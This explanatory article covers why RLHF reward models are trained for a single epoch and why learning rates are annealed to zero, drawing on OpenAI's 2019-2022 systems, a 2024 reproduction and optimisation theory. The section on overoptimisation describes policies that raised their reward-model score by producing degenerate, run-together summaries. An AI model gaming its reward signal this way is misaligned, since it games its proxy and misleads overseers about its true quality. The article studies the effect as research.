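# Single-epoch reward-model training and learning-rate annealing to zero in preference-based fine-tuning: the reasons and the evidence

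## What are a reward model, an epoch and a learning-rate schedule?

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on people's choices between answers. Teams use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula but that most people recognise when comparing two answers. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), teams first use the comparisons to train a reward model, a language model that outputs a single number for how much people would like an answer. They then train a second language model, the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

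Two practices have been common in preference-based fine-tuning since 2019. Teams usually train the reward model on each human label only once. Many also lower the learning rate, which scales how far each training step moves the model, until it reaches zero at the last step. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a single pass as the most common practice for reward models, "to avoid overfitting". Evaluating either practice requires defining some terms first, because papers use "epoch" for three different things and "cosine" for at least two different schedules.

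### From a prompt to a trained policy

Lambert writes that the accepted recipe around the time of ChatGPT's release had three stages: supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and policy training. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) publicly reproduced that recipe for one task, writing short summaries of Reddit posts. One of these posts will serve as a running example. Its writer is 22, has been in a relationship for five years, has developed feelings for a friend, has told the girlfriend about them, and wants them to go away. The post is the prompt. Answer A mentions only the feelings for the friend and the difficulty of getting rid of them. Answer B, which a person wrote, also mentions the long relationship and the confession.

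In supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, the model learns to predict the summaries people wrote of 116,722 such posts, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Answer A came from a model with one billion parameters (1B) that had been through only this stage.

Labellers read a prompt, here a post, with two answers, A and B, and pick the answer they like better. If a labeller picks B, the prompt, the two answers and that choice make up one preference pair, with B as the chosen answer and A as the rejected one. Developers make the reward model by copying the fine-tuned model, adding a small new output layer that produces one number, and training the copy to score chosen answers above rejected ones. The largest reward model that Huang and colleagues trained, at 6.9 billion parameters, scores A at −3.42 and B at −1.66. The difference, 1.76, is called the margin.

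In the last stage the policy, which starts as another copy of the fine-tuned model, writes its own answers to posts. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person labels anything here. After this stage the 1B policy produced a fuller summary of the same post, which scored 2.87, far above the human-written B. (Whether a reader would also put it that far above B is another matter.)

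Training recipes have since grown, and by 2026, according to Lambert, leading models go through many rounds of training, with large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Some of these pipelines still use preference reward models. For example, the final training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, used them alongside checkable problems.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

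A reward model needs a rule that turns scores into a prediction about people. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a positive strength p and sets the probability that answer i beats answer j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). If one writes each strength as e raised to the answer's score r, the probability becomes σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then looks for the parameters that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average of this loss:

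loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Only the margin enters. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of −1.66 has no meaning on its own. (Huang and colleagues shift theirs after training so that the human-written summaries average zero.)

| Margin | Predicted probability that the chosen answer wins | Loss | Pull on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
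| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 1.313 | 0.731 |

The last column is the absolute slope of the loss, which measures how strongly a pair pushes the model to widen its margin. It equals one minus the predicted probability, so pairs the model gets wrong push harder than pairs it gets right. For answers A and B, the margin of 1.76 corresponds to a loss of about 0.16 and a probability of about 85% that a person prefers B.

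The loss treats margins as probabilities, so their accuracy can be checked against people's choices. A reward model is calibrated if, among all the pairs to which it assigns 73%, people make the predicted choice about 73% of the time. Huang and colleagues found that larger margins went with higher accuracy on held-out pairs, but the predicted probabilities did not perfectly match the actual rates.

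### The policy's reward and PPO

The policy does not train on the raw score. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtract a charge for drifting away from the starting model, and later systems have mostly kept some version of it:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the size of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is why the penalty is called a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues use β = 0.05. If training has made an answer e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is 10 and the penalty is 0.5, so a score of 2.87 becomes a reward of 2.37. Ziegler and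 colleagues give several purposes for the penalty, the most important here being to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid.

The algorithm that raises this reward is usually PPO, short for Proximal Policy Optimization, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The policy writes a batch of answers, and the algorithm estimates for each token an advantage: how much better things turned out than a second network, the value model, had forecast. It then makes several passes over that same batch, raising the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowering that of the others, before it throws the batch away and samples a new one. To stop those repeated passes from dragging the policy too far, PPO clips the objective, which for each token is

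min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's probability now, divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a good token brings no further gain once it is 1.2 times as probable as it was at sampling.

Reusing a batch without any such limit can make the policy perform much worse. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or a penalty, though the second average was negative only because of one task. These were small networks controlling simulated bodies, so the scores do not carry over to language models, but the clip is there to prevent this kind of failure.

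### Steps, batches and three kinds of epoch

A batch is a group of training examples processed together, and a step is one update of the model's parameters. An epoch is one pass over the whole training set. Huang and colleagues trained their reward model for one epoch on 92,858 preference pairs in batches of 64, which took about 1,451 steps. A second epoch would have shown the model the same pairs again, with the same labels.

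PPO papers also call each pass over a freshly sampled batch an "epoch". Ziegler and colleagues use the word both ways in neighbouring paragraphs, training the reward model for a single epoch and the policy for four PPO epochs per batch. The two have little in common. A PPO epoch repeats text that the policy has just written and the reward model has scored, which the algorithm discards after a few passes, so "PPO pass" is the clearer name. In the run by Huang and colleagues, the policy wrote one million answers in batches of 512 and the algorithm made four passes over each batch, which comes to roughly 1,950 batches and 7,800 updates.

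The same run had only 116,722 prompts, so it used each post between eight and nine times. The settings table in that paper lists this as "~8.56 epochs", a third use of the word. Only the posts repeat here, because the policy writes a new answer each time and the reward model scores that answer.

"Single-epoch" reward-model training means only that the human labels are used once. The same system can use its sampled batches four times and its prompts more than eight times.

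### Learning-rate schedules

At each step the program computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters the other way. Plain gradient descent moves them by the learning rate times the gradient. The systems above use Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by a running measure of its size (Kingma and Ba, 2014). This cancels the gradient's scale, so the learning rate roughly limits how far any parameter moves in one step.

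A learning-rate schedule changes the learning rate during training. In the formulas, P is the peak rate, t is the current step and T is the last step. The formulas omit the brief warmup at the start of many runs, when the rate climbs from near zero to P.

| Schedule | Rate at step t | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | P | 100% of P | 100% | 100% |
| Linear decay to zero | P · (1 − t/T) | 100% | 50% | 0% |
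| Cosine decay to zero | P · ½(1 + cos(πt/T)) | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Cosine decay to 10% | P · (0.1 + 0.45(1 + cos(πt/T))) | 100% | 55% | 10% |

Both cosine rows use the same formula. In *SGDR*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2016) proposed lowering the learning rate along a cosine curve from a maximum to a minimum, then abruptly raising it and repeating the decay. Language-model training generally uses a single decay without restarts, and the choice of minimum determines which row applies. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) applies the schedule to Adam as a multiplier on its base rate.

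In pre-training, when a language model first learns from raw text, the standard learning-rate schedule has been warmup followed by cosine decay to 10% of the peak rate. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) document this practice in *Straight to Zero* and argue for linear decay to zero instead. Fine-tuning papers often describe the schedule only as "cosine". For example, Huang and colleagues name the schedule for their reward model but give no end value, so a reader has to check the code to learn whether the rate reached zero.

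Linear and cosine decay to zero give the same learning rate at the start, middle and end of a run, but differ in between. Three quarters of the way through, the linear rate is 25% of the peak and the cosine rate is about 15%. Both average half the peak over the whole run. An annealed run therefore has only half as much total movement available as a constant run with the same peak rate, in addition to taking smaller steps at the end. A fair comparison has to tune the peak separately for each schedule.

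When each label appears only once and the learning rate falls to zero, a label's place in the shuffled order determines how large an update it can cause. Under linear decay, the last tenth of the labels get an average rate of 5% of the peak. Under cosine decay to zero, they get less than 1%, so several thousand of the 92,858 comparisons in the example above would have barely changed the model.

### Overfitting and overoptimisation

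A reward model overfits when training goes too far and it fits its training labels, including their accidents and mistakes, in ways that make its predictions on held-out labels worse. Lambert stresses that training accuracy and held-out accuracy measure the same task on different data, so one can detect overfitting by watching for the point where training accuracy keeps rising while held-out accuracy declines.

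A gap between training and held-out accuracy is not enough to diagnose overfitting, because the gap alone doesn't show that further training made the held-out predictions worse. The reward models of Huang and colleagues chose correctly on between 63% and 69% of held-out pairs, depending on model size, and did better on the training data. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower held-out accuracy to a much wider mix of models in the held-out set, which had 241 distinct pairings of answer sources, against 47 in the training set.

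Overoptimisation happens to the policy, whose score from the reward model keeps rising while the quality that people care about peaks and then falls. The policy gets better at earning a high score on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score is only a stand-in for human judgement.

Two of the 1B policies that Huang and colleagues trained illustrate this. They drifted unusually far from their starting model, reaching a KL divergence of around 50 in one run and 85 in the other. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points, but both runs ended with a higher total reward even after this penalty. Their summaries had degenerated into words run together without spaces. A GPT model acting as judge preferred them to the human-written summaries less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best 6.9B policy's summaries. The small reward model was weak from the start,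 since its choices matched those of GPT-3.5 in only about 40% of cases. The collapse may therefore be due as much to the reward model's poor quality as to over-optimizing against it.

Held-out human comparisons can reveal overfitting before policy training starts. They are much less useful for detecting overoptimisation, because they contain only answers that existed when people did the labelling and none of the run-together text that the policy later learned to produce.

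## What did the first systems do, and what reasons did they give?

Both practices go back to a 2019 OpenAI project described by Ziegler and colleagues. They explained why they trained the reward model on each label only once. Their released code also lowers the learning rate to zero for both the reward model and the policy, but their paper neither mentions nor explains this. OpenAI's next three systems kept the single epoch, but at least one of them did not lower the learning rate to zero.

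### One pass over 5,000 labels

Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 on two kinds of task. In the style tasks, the model continued book passages in a positive or vividly descriptive style. In the summarisation tasks, it summarised Reddit posts or news articles. They needed about 5,000 human labels to get good results on the style tasks, and used about 60,000 to train the summarisation models.

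For each label, a person read four answers to one prompt and picked the best. The loss was therefore a four-way version of the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log( e^(r_b) / (e^(r₀) + e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃)) )

Here r_b is the score of the answer the person picked. With only two answers, the formula reduces to the usual two-way loss.

The reward model started at a learning rate of 1.77 × 10⁻⁵, with batches of 8 labels for the style tasks and 32 for summarisation. The team used a single epoch "to avoid overfitting to the small amount of human data". For a style task, that meant 5,000 / 8 = 625 steps, and for summarisation 60,000 / 32 = 1,875. (Both counts are approximate, because the label totals include some that the team collected for validation or to check whether labellers agreed.)

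The team gives no argument beyond that sentence and reports no comparison with a second epoch. In the same sentence, they say they turned off dropout, a common guard against overfitting that randomly disables parts of a network during training. The single pass was therefore the main protection they described.

The researchers cited how few labels they had, but the labels were also noisy. When the researchers chose among four answers, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers on only 38% of sentiment comparisons and 46% of Reddit summaries. A reward model that memorised these labels would have memorised many choices that another careful reader would not have made.

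On the style tasks, a second pass over the labels probably would not have helped much either, since even four times as many fresh labels made little difference. Evaluators compared policies whose reward models had trained on 5,000 and 20,000 labels, and preferred the 20,000-label policy only 52% of the time for sentiment and 53% for vivid description. This reasoning doesn't carry over to summarisation, which is a harder task.

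### Retraining from a fresh start

For summarisation, the team kept collecting labels while the policy trained. As the policy changes, it writes answers less and less like those that people have already compared, so the reward model's scores become less trustworthy. Ziegler and colleagues set a target for how many labels they wanted before the policy wrote its n-th answer:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

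N₀ is the number of labels at the start, N is the final number, and the policy writes two million answers in all. The square puts most of the labelling early, so the team would have three quarters of the labels it planned to add halfway through the run.

They trained a reward model before the policy's first answer and retrained it 19 more times, at evenly spaced label counts. Each time, they started again from the original language model with a new random output layer and made one pass through all the labels collected so far.

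The team could therefore use an early label to train 20 reward models, but each model trained on it only once. If the team had kept training one model on the growing dataset, that model would have trained on the earliest labels 20 times. Starting each model from scratch limited training to one epoch but repeated a lot of computation.

In 71% of comparisons, labellers preferred the Reddit policy trained with ongoing label collection to the one trained without it. Ongoing collection made no clear difference on the style tasks. These comparisons test the value of new labels, not of restarting.

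In 2021, an OpenAI team training models to summarise whole books tried an alternative that used less computation. They started each new reward model from the previous one and trained it only on the labels that had arrived since, so this method also used each label only once. They could not tell whether it worked better or worse.

### Annealing in the released code

Ziegler and colleagues list one learning rate for the reward model and two for the policy, 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ for style tasks and 7.07 × 10⁻⁶ for summarisation. A reader with only the paper would reasonably assume these rates stayed constant.

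The same section describes a cosine decay to zero that applies to the supervised baselines, not to the reward model. These baselines learned to imitate reference summaries and served as a comparison. For them, the team tried eight starting learning rates between 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴, used dropout of 0.1, and kept the model with the best validation loss.

In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an October 2023 blog post (not the 2024 paper with almost the same title), Huang and colleagues went through OpenAI's released code line by line. They found that it anneals the learning rate to zero during the reward model's single epoch and again over the policy's training run, and they cite the exact lines in the two training scripts. They repeat the 2019 explanation for the single epoch but give no reason for the annealing.

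OpenAI's public code supports only a 124-million-parameter model, and only training without ongoing label collection. The main 774-million-parameter runs probably used the same schedule, but this is an inference. The code also cannot show what happened to the learning rate across the 19 retrainings.

Second, Huang and colleagues wrote their own version of the program, and its learning curves on the style tasks nearly matched the original's. This supports their reading of the code but provides little evidence about whether annealing helps, because they copied the original's settings and did not test alternatives.

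### OpenAI's systems from 2020 to 2022

OpenAI's 2020 system also summarised Reddit posts, with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Its reward models trained for one epoch in batches of 64 with a cosine learning-rate schedule. The developers tried at least seven starting learning rates and between three and ten random seeds, then kept the reward model that did best on validation data. They needed several seeds because the order of the training data and the random starting values of the output layer affected the result.

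One would expect some dependence on the order of the labels when each label appears once and the learning rate falls during the run, but the developers did not test whether the schedule caused it. They described no search over the number of epochs and gave no reason for choosing a single epoch.

They also didn't say where the cosine schedule ended. It could have ended at zero, as with the 2019 supervised baselines, or at 10% of the peak, the floor they reported for pre-training the same family of models. They decayed the policy's learning rate linearly, again without stating the end value. They picked its starting values after a little experimentation and some rough extrapolation across model sizes.

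The 2021 book-summarising team wrote that their settings followed the 2020 system. They trained the reward model for one epoch with cosine learning-rate decay, and used linear decay for the policy. They searched for learning rates separately at each model size, but only very roughly for the largest policy, which had 175 billion parameters.

InstructGPT, the 2022 system that OpenAI trained to follow users' instructions, departed from this pattern. Its labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36. The reward model overfitted within a single pass when the developers shuffled the pairs as if they were independent, so they put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch. A batch of 64 prompts could hold up to 2,304 pairs.

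InstructGPT's reward model trained for one epoch, with a learning rate that fell along a cosine curve to 10% of its starting value rather than to zero. The policy's learning rate rose during a short warmup and then stayed constant, while the developers kept a running average of the policy's parameters to smooth out fluctuations between updates.

### The 2024 reproduction

In their 2024 reproduction of the 2020 system, Huang and colleagues kept the single epoch and the shapes of both learning-rate schedules but changed the starting rate. They used 3 × 10⁻⁶ for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO, whereas the 2020 team had searched for a good rate at each stage. They ran everything with four random seeds.

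Larger reward models still predicted held-out choices better, and larger policies generally wrote better summaries. The recipe therefore seems to work without tuning the starting learning rate for each stage. The four seeds used the same number of epochs and the same learning-rate schedules, so these runs don't show how much either mattered.

These are the reward-model settings side by side:

| System | Labels | Epochs | Batch size | Starting rate | Schedule | Final rate |
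|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, style tasks | About 5,000 | 1 | 8 | 1.77 × 10⁻⁵ | Annealed, in the released code | 0 in the code; not stated in the paper |
| 2019, summaries | About 60,000 | 1 | 32 | 1.77 × 10⁻⁵ | Annealed, in the released code | 0 in the code; not stated in the paper |
| 2020, Reddit summaries | Up to 64,000 in a trial of data size | 1 | 64 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ (1.3B); 5 × 10⁻⁶ (6.7B) | Cosine | Not stated |
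| 2021, book summaries | About 100,000, including written demonstrations | 1 | Not stated | Chosen by search | Cosine | Not stated |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Rankings for 33,207 prompts | 1 | 64 prompts | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | Cosine | 10% of the starting rate |
| 2024 reproduction | 92,858 pairs | 1 | 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Cosine | Not stated |

Only the "Epochs" column has the same value in every row, but the number of training steps in that one epoch varied. It was about 519 for InstructGPT, 1,451 for the 2024 reproduction and 1,875 for the 2019 summarisation model. Two epochs on InstructGPT's labels would still have taken fewer steps than one epoch did for either of the other two.

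The difference in learning rates widens the gap. Under Adam, the sum of the learning rates over a run gives a rough upper limit on how far any parameter can move. The limit is about 0.0026 for InstructGPT's reward model. It is about 0.017 for the 2019 summarisation model, more than six times as high, assuming that the annealing in the released code applied there too. The models differ in size and their batches differ in content, so these numbers do not measure how much each model learned. They do show that the teams shared a rule about reusing labels but not about how long to train.

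### The policy reused its prompts

The one-epoch rule never covered the policy, which uses no human labels. Its settings varied more:

| System | Answers written | Batch size | PPO passes per batch | Starting rate | Schedule | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, style tasks | 2,000,000 | 1,024 | 4 | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | Annealed, in the released code | 0 in the code; not stated in the paper |
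| 2019, summaries | 2,000,000 | 512 | 4 | 7.07 × 10⁻⁶ | Annealed, in the released code | 0 in the code; not stated in the paper |
| 2020, Reddit summaries | 1,000,000 | 512 (1.3B); 256 (6.7B) | 4 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ (1.3B); 7 × 10⁻⁶ (6.7B) | Linear | Not stated |
| 2021, book summaries | Up to 200,000 | Not stated | Not stated | Chosen by search | Linear | Not stated |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 256,000 | 512 | 1 | Not listed with the other settings | Constant after warmup | Same as the peak |
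| 2024 reproduction | 1,000,000 | 512 | 4 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Linear | Not stated |

On a 2019 style task, the policy was trained on two million answers in batches of 1,024, or about 1,953 batches. Four passes over each batch, with one update per pass, gave the policy about 7,800 updates, compared with 625 for its reward model. InstructGPT made only one pass over each of its 500 batches but split each batch into eight parts, which gave its policy 4,000 updates.

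The 2024 reproduction was not unusual in using each Reddit post about 8.6 times. InstructGPT's policy generated 256,000 answers to about 31,000 distinct prompts, or about eight per prompt.

Huang and colleagues call it "an educated guess" that the 2020 policy also reused its prompts. They are probably right, but their estimate of how often may be too high for the original system. They assumed that the policy drew on the 116,722 posts from supervised fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI's team reported training it on a larger collection of 287,790 posts, with about 5% held out. To produce one million answers, the policy would then have answered each post between three and four times.

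### Reasons given at the time and reasons supplied later

The developers gave two reasons for training the reward model for a single epoch. The 2019 team cited the small amount of human data. In 2022, InstructGPT's developers added that training for several epochs quickly worsened the reward model's predictions on held-out labels. The 2020 team listed the setting without giving a reason, and the 2021 team and the 2024 reproduction adopted it from them.

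Overlapping teams at one company built the first five of the six systems marked "1" in the first table, and the sixth is a deliberate copy of the third. The six entries are therefore much weaker evidence than six independent decisions would be.

None of these teams gave a reason for annealing to zero. InstructGPT's developers reported that their reward model was not very sensitive to the learning rate or its schedule, which if anything suggests that they thought the choice mattered little. The explicit arguments for decaying to zero came later, from other work. For example, Bergsma and colleagues argued for it in 2025, but in pre-training. Such arguments may well explain why annealing works in preference-based fine-tuning, but they are not evidence of the 2019 team's reasons.

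Ziegler and colleagues also switched off dropout in both the policy and the reward model without explaining why. Five years later, Huang and colleagues gave a reason for doing so in the policy model. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token a slightly different probability each time, so PPO's ratio of new to old probability would differ from 1 before the policy had changed. This is a good reason in PPO, but it does not apply to a reward model, where they disabled dropout only for consistency.

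OpenAI did not limit all fine-tuning to a single epoch. It ran InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning for 16 epochs, even though the loss on held-out examples started to rise after the first. It accepted this overfitting because the answers kept getting better scores from the reward model and better ratings from people.

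## Why would a second pass over the same labels do harm?

The InstructGPT paper does not explain why extra epochs harmed the reward model, but several things probably contribute. Labels the model has already seen are no longer independent evidence about people's preferences, and many of them are noisy. The Bradley-Terry loss on a pair also keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the labeled preference.

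### Why repeated labels are not fresh evidence

Training aims for a low expected loss on new pairs, F(w) = E[f(w, z)], where w stands for the model's parameters, z for a random labelled pair and f for the loss on that pair. Nobody can compute F directly, so each step uses the gradient on the pairs at hand. On a first pass over independent pairs, this works well. The parameters w_t depend only on earlier pairs, and the next pair z_t is independent of those, so

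E[ ∇f(w_t, z_t) | w_t ] = ∇F(w_t)

During the first pass, the gradient from any one pair may point the wrong way, but on average it equals the gradient of the expected loss on new data. On a second pass, the weights w_t already depend on the pair z_t, so this equality generally fails.

Suppose people don't care about length, but by chance the labellers picked the longer answer in 53% of the training pairs. After one pass, the model slightly overrates long answers. Training on new pairs would, on average, reduce this bias, but a second pass over the old pairs increases it because the longer answer is still the preferred one in 53% of them.

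The argument assumes that the pairs are independent, but training for only one epoch does not guarantee this. When an InstructGPT labeller ranked nine answers, each answer appeared in eight pairs. When those pairs were shuffled separately, the reward model trained on the same text up to eight times in one epoch, which helps explain why it overfitted before any label was repeated.

This follows mathematically, but it shows only that the second pass loses a guarantee. The training pairs still resemble new pairs, and a biased gradient can still improve a model that has a lot left to learn.

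### What theory predicts for several passes

*Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) contains the most pessimistic result. Stochastic gradient descent trains a model in small steps, each using one example or batch. With n examples and a step size proportional to 1/√n, one pass brings the expected loss to within about 1/√n of the best achievable, and no method does better in the worst case. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni construct problems on which a second pass at the same step size raises that gap to a constant that does not shrink as n grows.

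From the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess is of order

1/(ηT) + η√T

up to a cap, where η is the step size and T is the total number of steps. More training shrinks the first term and increases the second. With η = 1/√n and T = 2n, the second term is √2 for every n. A smaller step size limits the damage, but the best choice, η = T^(−3/4), still leaves an excess of order T^(−1/4). For 10,000 examples and two passes that is about 0.08, compared with 0.01 after one pass, ignoring constant factors.

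A second pass can do harm through memorisation. After a full pass, the parameters can encode the whole training set, so later gradient updates can move the parameters towards a solution that fits those examples and fails on others. This cannot happen during the first pass, because the parameters cannot depend on examples the model has not yet seen.

However, these problems were constructed to produce harm, with far more parameters than examples and a loss that is not smooth. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open whether the same happens with a smooth loss, such as the Bradley-Terry loss. Their proofs also require the loss to be convex in the parameters, which a language model's loss is not.

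Results for linear regression are more favourable to multiple passes. *Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems* (Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach, 2018) shows that one pass is statistically optimal for easy, low-dimensional problems, but that hard problems need several passes, and that the number needed grows with the dataset. *Why Does Multi-Epoch Training Help?* (2021) proves a faster rate for several passes than for one under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is far above its minimum.

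In *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025) separate two effects of extra steps, which reduce bias (the error from patterns the model hasn't learned yet) but increase variance (the error from noise it has absorbed). In their setting, the balance between the two depends on an exponent a, which measures how quickly the variation in the inputs concentrates in a few directions, and an exponent b, which does the same for the signal. If a is larger than b and the model is large enough, repeated data work about as well as fresh data for up to roughly N^(a/b − 1) passes over N examples. For a = 2, b = 1.5 and N = 100,000, that is about 46 passes, which would cut the excess error from about 0.056 to 0.022, ignoring constants and logarithms. If b is at least as large as a, one pass is enough. Nobody knows the corresponding exponents for preference data,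 or whether this simple a description would fit.

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares repeated passes with fresh data in one class of regression problems. At first, training for K epochs on N examples works as well as one pass over K times as many examples. As K grows, the gain levels off at a multiple proportional to log N, after which further passes neither help nor hurt. This result depends on choosing the best learning rate separately for each number of epochs, so it doesn't guarantee that adding an epoch at the old rate is harmless.

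Yan and colleagues also find that the log N comes from using a constant learning rate. With a suitably decaying rate, one pass gets within a constant factor of the best possible error, so more passes can reduce the error by at most a constant factor, however large the dataset. At least in linear regression, an annealed first pass therefore leaves less for a second pass to improve.

### Noisy labels and memorisation

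OpenAI's 2020 summarisation team took much more care over labelling than the 2019 team had. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room for questions. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73% (give or take about four points), compared with 50% for guessing.

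An agreement rate of 73% implies a lot of noise in the labels. If every comparison were equally hard, each person would side with the majority about 84% of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. About 16% of individual labels, or more than 10,000 of the 64,832 in the comparisons that OpenAI released, would then go against what most people prefer. If instead everyone agreed on some comparisons and chose at random on the rest, they would have to be choosing at random on 54% of them.

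On the first pass, a model predicts each pair's label before training on it, so it can succeed only by using patterns that hold across pairs. On the second, it can also reproduce labels it memorised on the first, including ones that most people would dispute. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so the 92,858 labels in Huang and colleagues' reproduction amount to less than 12 kilobytes. Their largest reward model, with 6.9 billion parameters, had more than enough capacity to memorise them.

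Large pre-trained models seem able to memorise examples after one exposure. In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) fine-tuned a language model for three epochs on multiple-choice science questions. The training loss dropped suddenly from 0.8 to 0.5 after the first epoch and to under 0.2 after the second, but hardly improved within the later epochs. They suspected a bug, but other developers had seen the same sudden drops using different training code.

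They then trained for two epochs with the examples in the same order, raising and lowering the learning rate within each epoch. In the second epoch, the training loss fell sharply on batches that the model had first seen at a high learning rate and rose on those it had first seen at a low one, as one would expect if the model had memorised batches more strongly when the learning rate was higher. This also means that annealing, by lowering the learning rate, limits both how strongly the model memorises the last labels of a first epoch and how much it learns from them.

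Weights & Biases' *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?*, a companion piece, compares three epochs on 5,000 coding examples with one epoch on 15,000, both at a constant learning rate. The sudden drops in loss appeared only with repeated data. In another comparison, validation loss worsened almost as soon as the examples began to repeat when the learning rate was high, but worsened little until the third epoch when the rate was lower.

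These are informal experiments on other tasks, and Howard and Whitaker offer memorisation as a hypothesis. But the steps were especially strong in classification, and a reward model is in effect a two-way classifier. They may be hard to see in a reward model's training curve, because a linear learning-rate decay to zero over the whole run can smooth the transitions between epochs.

Heavy repetition does not always ruin a reward model. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons between short clips of gameplay. They first trained each model on 500 labels for 50,000 batches of 16, so without extra automatic labels, the model used each label at least 1,600 times on average. In most games, agents trained with these rewards and expert demonstrations still beat agents trained only to imitate the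 expert.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used strong safeguards against overfitting, including dropout, noise on the inputs and a penalty on large weights that was increased when validation loss rose too far above training loss. It also assumed that labellers answered at random 10% of the time, and so replaced P, the predicted probability of the label, with 0.9P + 0.05 in the loss. This lets the model treat an implausible label as a mistake. If the model scores one option 5 points above the other and the label prefers the lower-scored one, the gradient of the loss with respect to that margin has a size of 0.11, compared with 0.99 without the adjustment.

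The Atari experiments are only loosely comparable to language-model training. The network was small and started from random parameters, and most runs used labels computed from the game's score. In the runs with human labels, 5% to 10% of the labels were mistakes, a rate that did little harm in most games but considerable harm in one. The experiments show that people can reuse preference labels many times with the right safeguards, but they don't show that this would work for a large pre-trained model.

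### A pair with one label has no best margin

The Bradley-Terry loss makes memorised noise more damaging, because the gradient from a single label never quite reaches zero. If 100 people judge the same pair and 73 choose answer B, the opposing labels balance at a margin of log(73/27), or about 1. If only one person judges it, there is no opposing label, so the loss on that pair keeps falling however large the margin gets. Only the end of training, regularisation or the influence of other pairs can stop the margin from growing.

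*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates the problem with a three-armed bandit, a toy problem with three options, called arms, that each have a fixed reward. Arm 1 has a reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 have a reward of 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, arm 1 should win 73% of its comparisons with either of the others. The dataset compares arms 1 and 2 a thousand times but arms 1 and 3 only once.

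With probability 0.27, that single comparison comes out wrong. A model free to choose any score for each arm then lowers its training loss by raising arm 3 above arm 1 without limit. The expected loss on new comparisons of arms 1 and 3 rises accordingly:

| Score of arm 1 minus score of arm 3 | Expected loss on new comparisons of the two |
|---|---|
| 1 (the true margin) | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1.35 |
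| −2 | 1.59 |
| −5 | 3.66 |

The second and third rows show that overconfidence does harm even if the single label was right. A wrong label does more harm and also gives the wrong arm the highest score. A policy trained on these scores without a KL penalty would choose arm 3, which is worth nothing.

Stopping early avoids this. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all arms start with equal scores, one gradient step over the whole dataset gives each arm a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. With typical results for the thousand comparisons, that difference is about 461 for arm 1, even after its loss to arm 3, and 1 for arm 3. Arm 1 stays far ahead because the single comparison with arm 3 has had very little influence so far. Zhu and colleagues use this result to explain why one or two epochs work well for reward models, though one epoch of training a language reward model usually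 takes hundreds of gradient steps or more.

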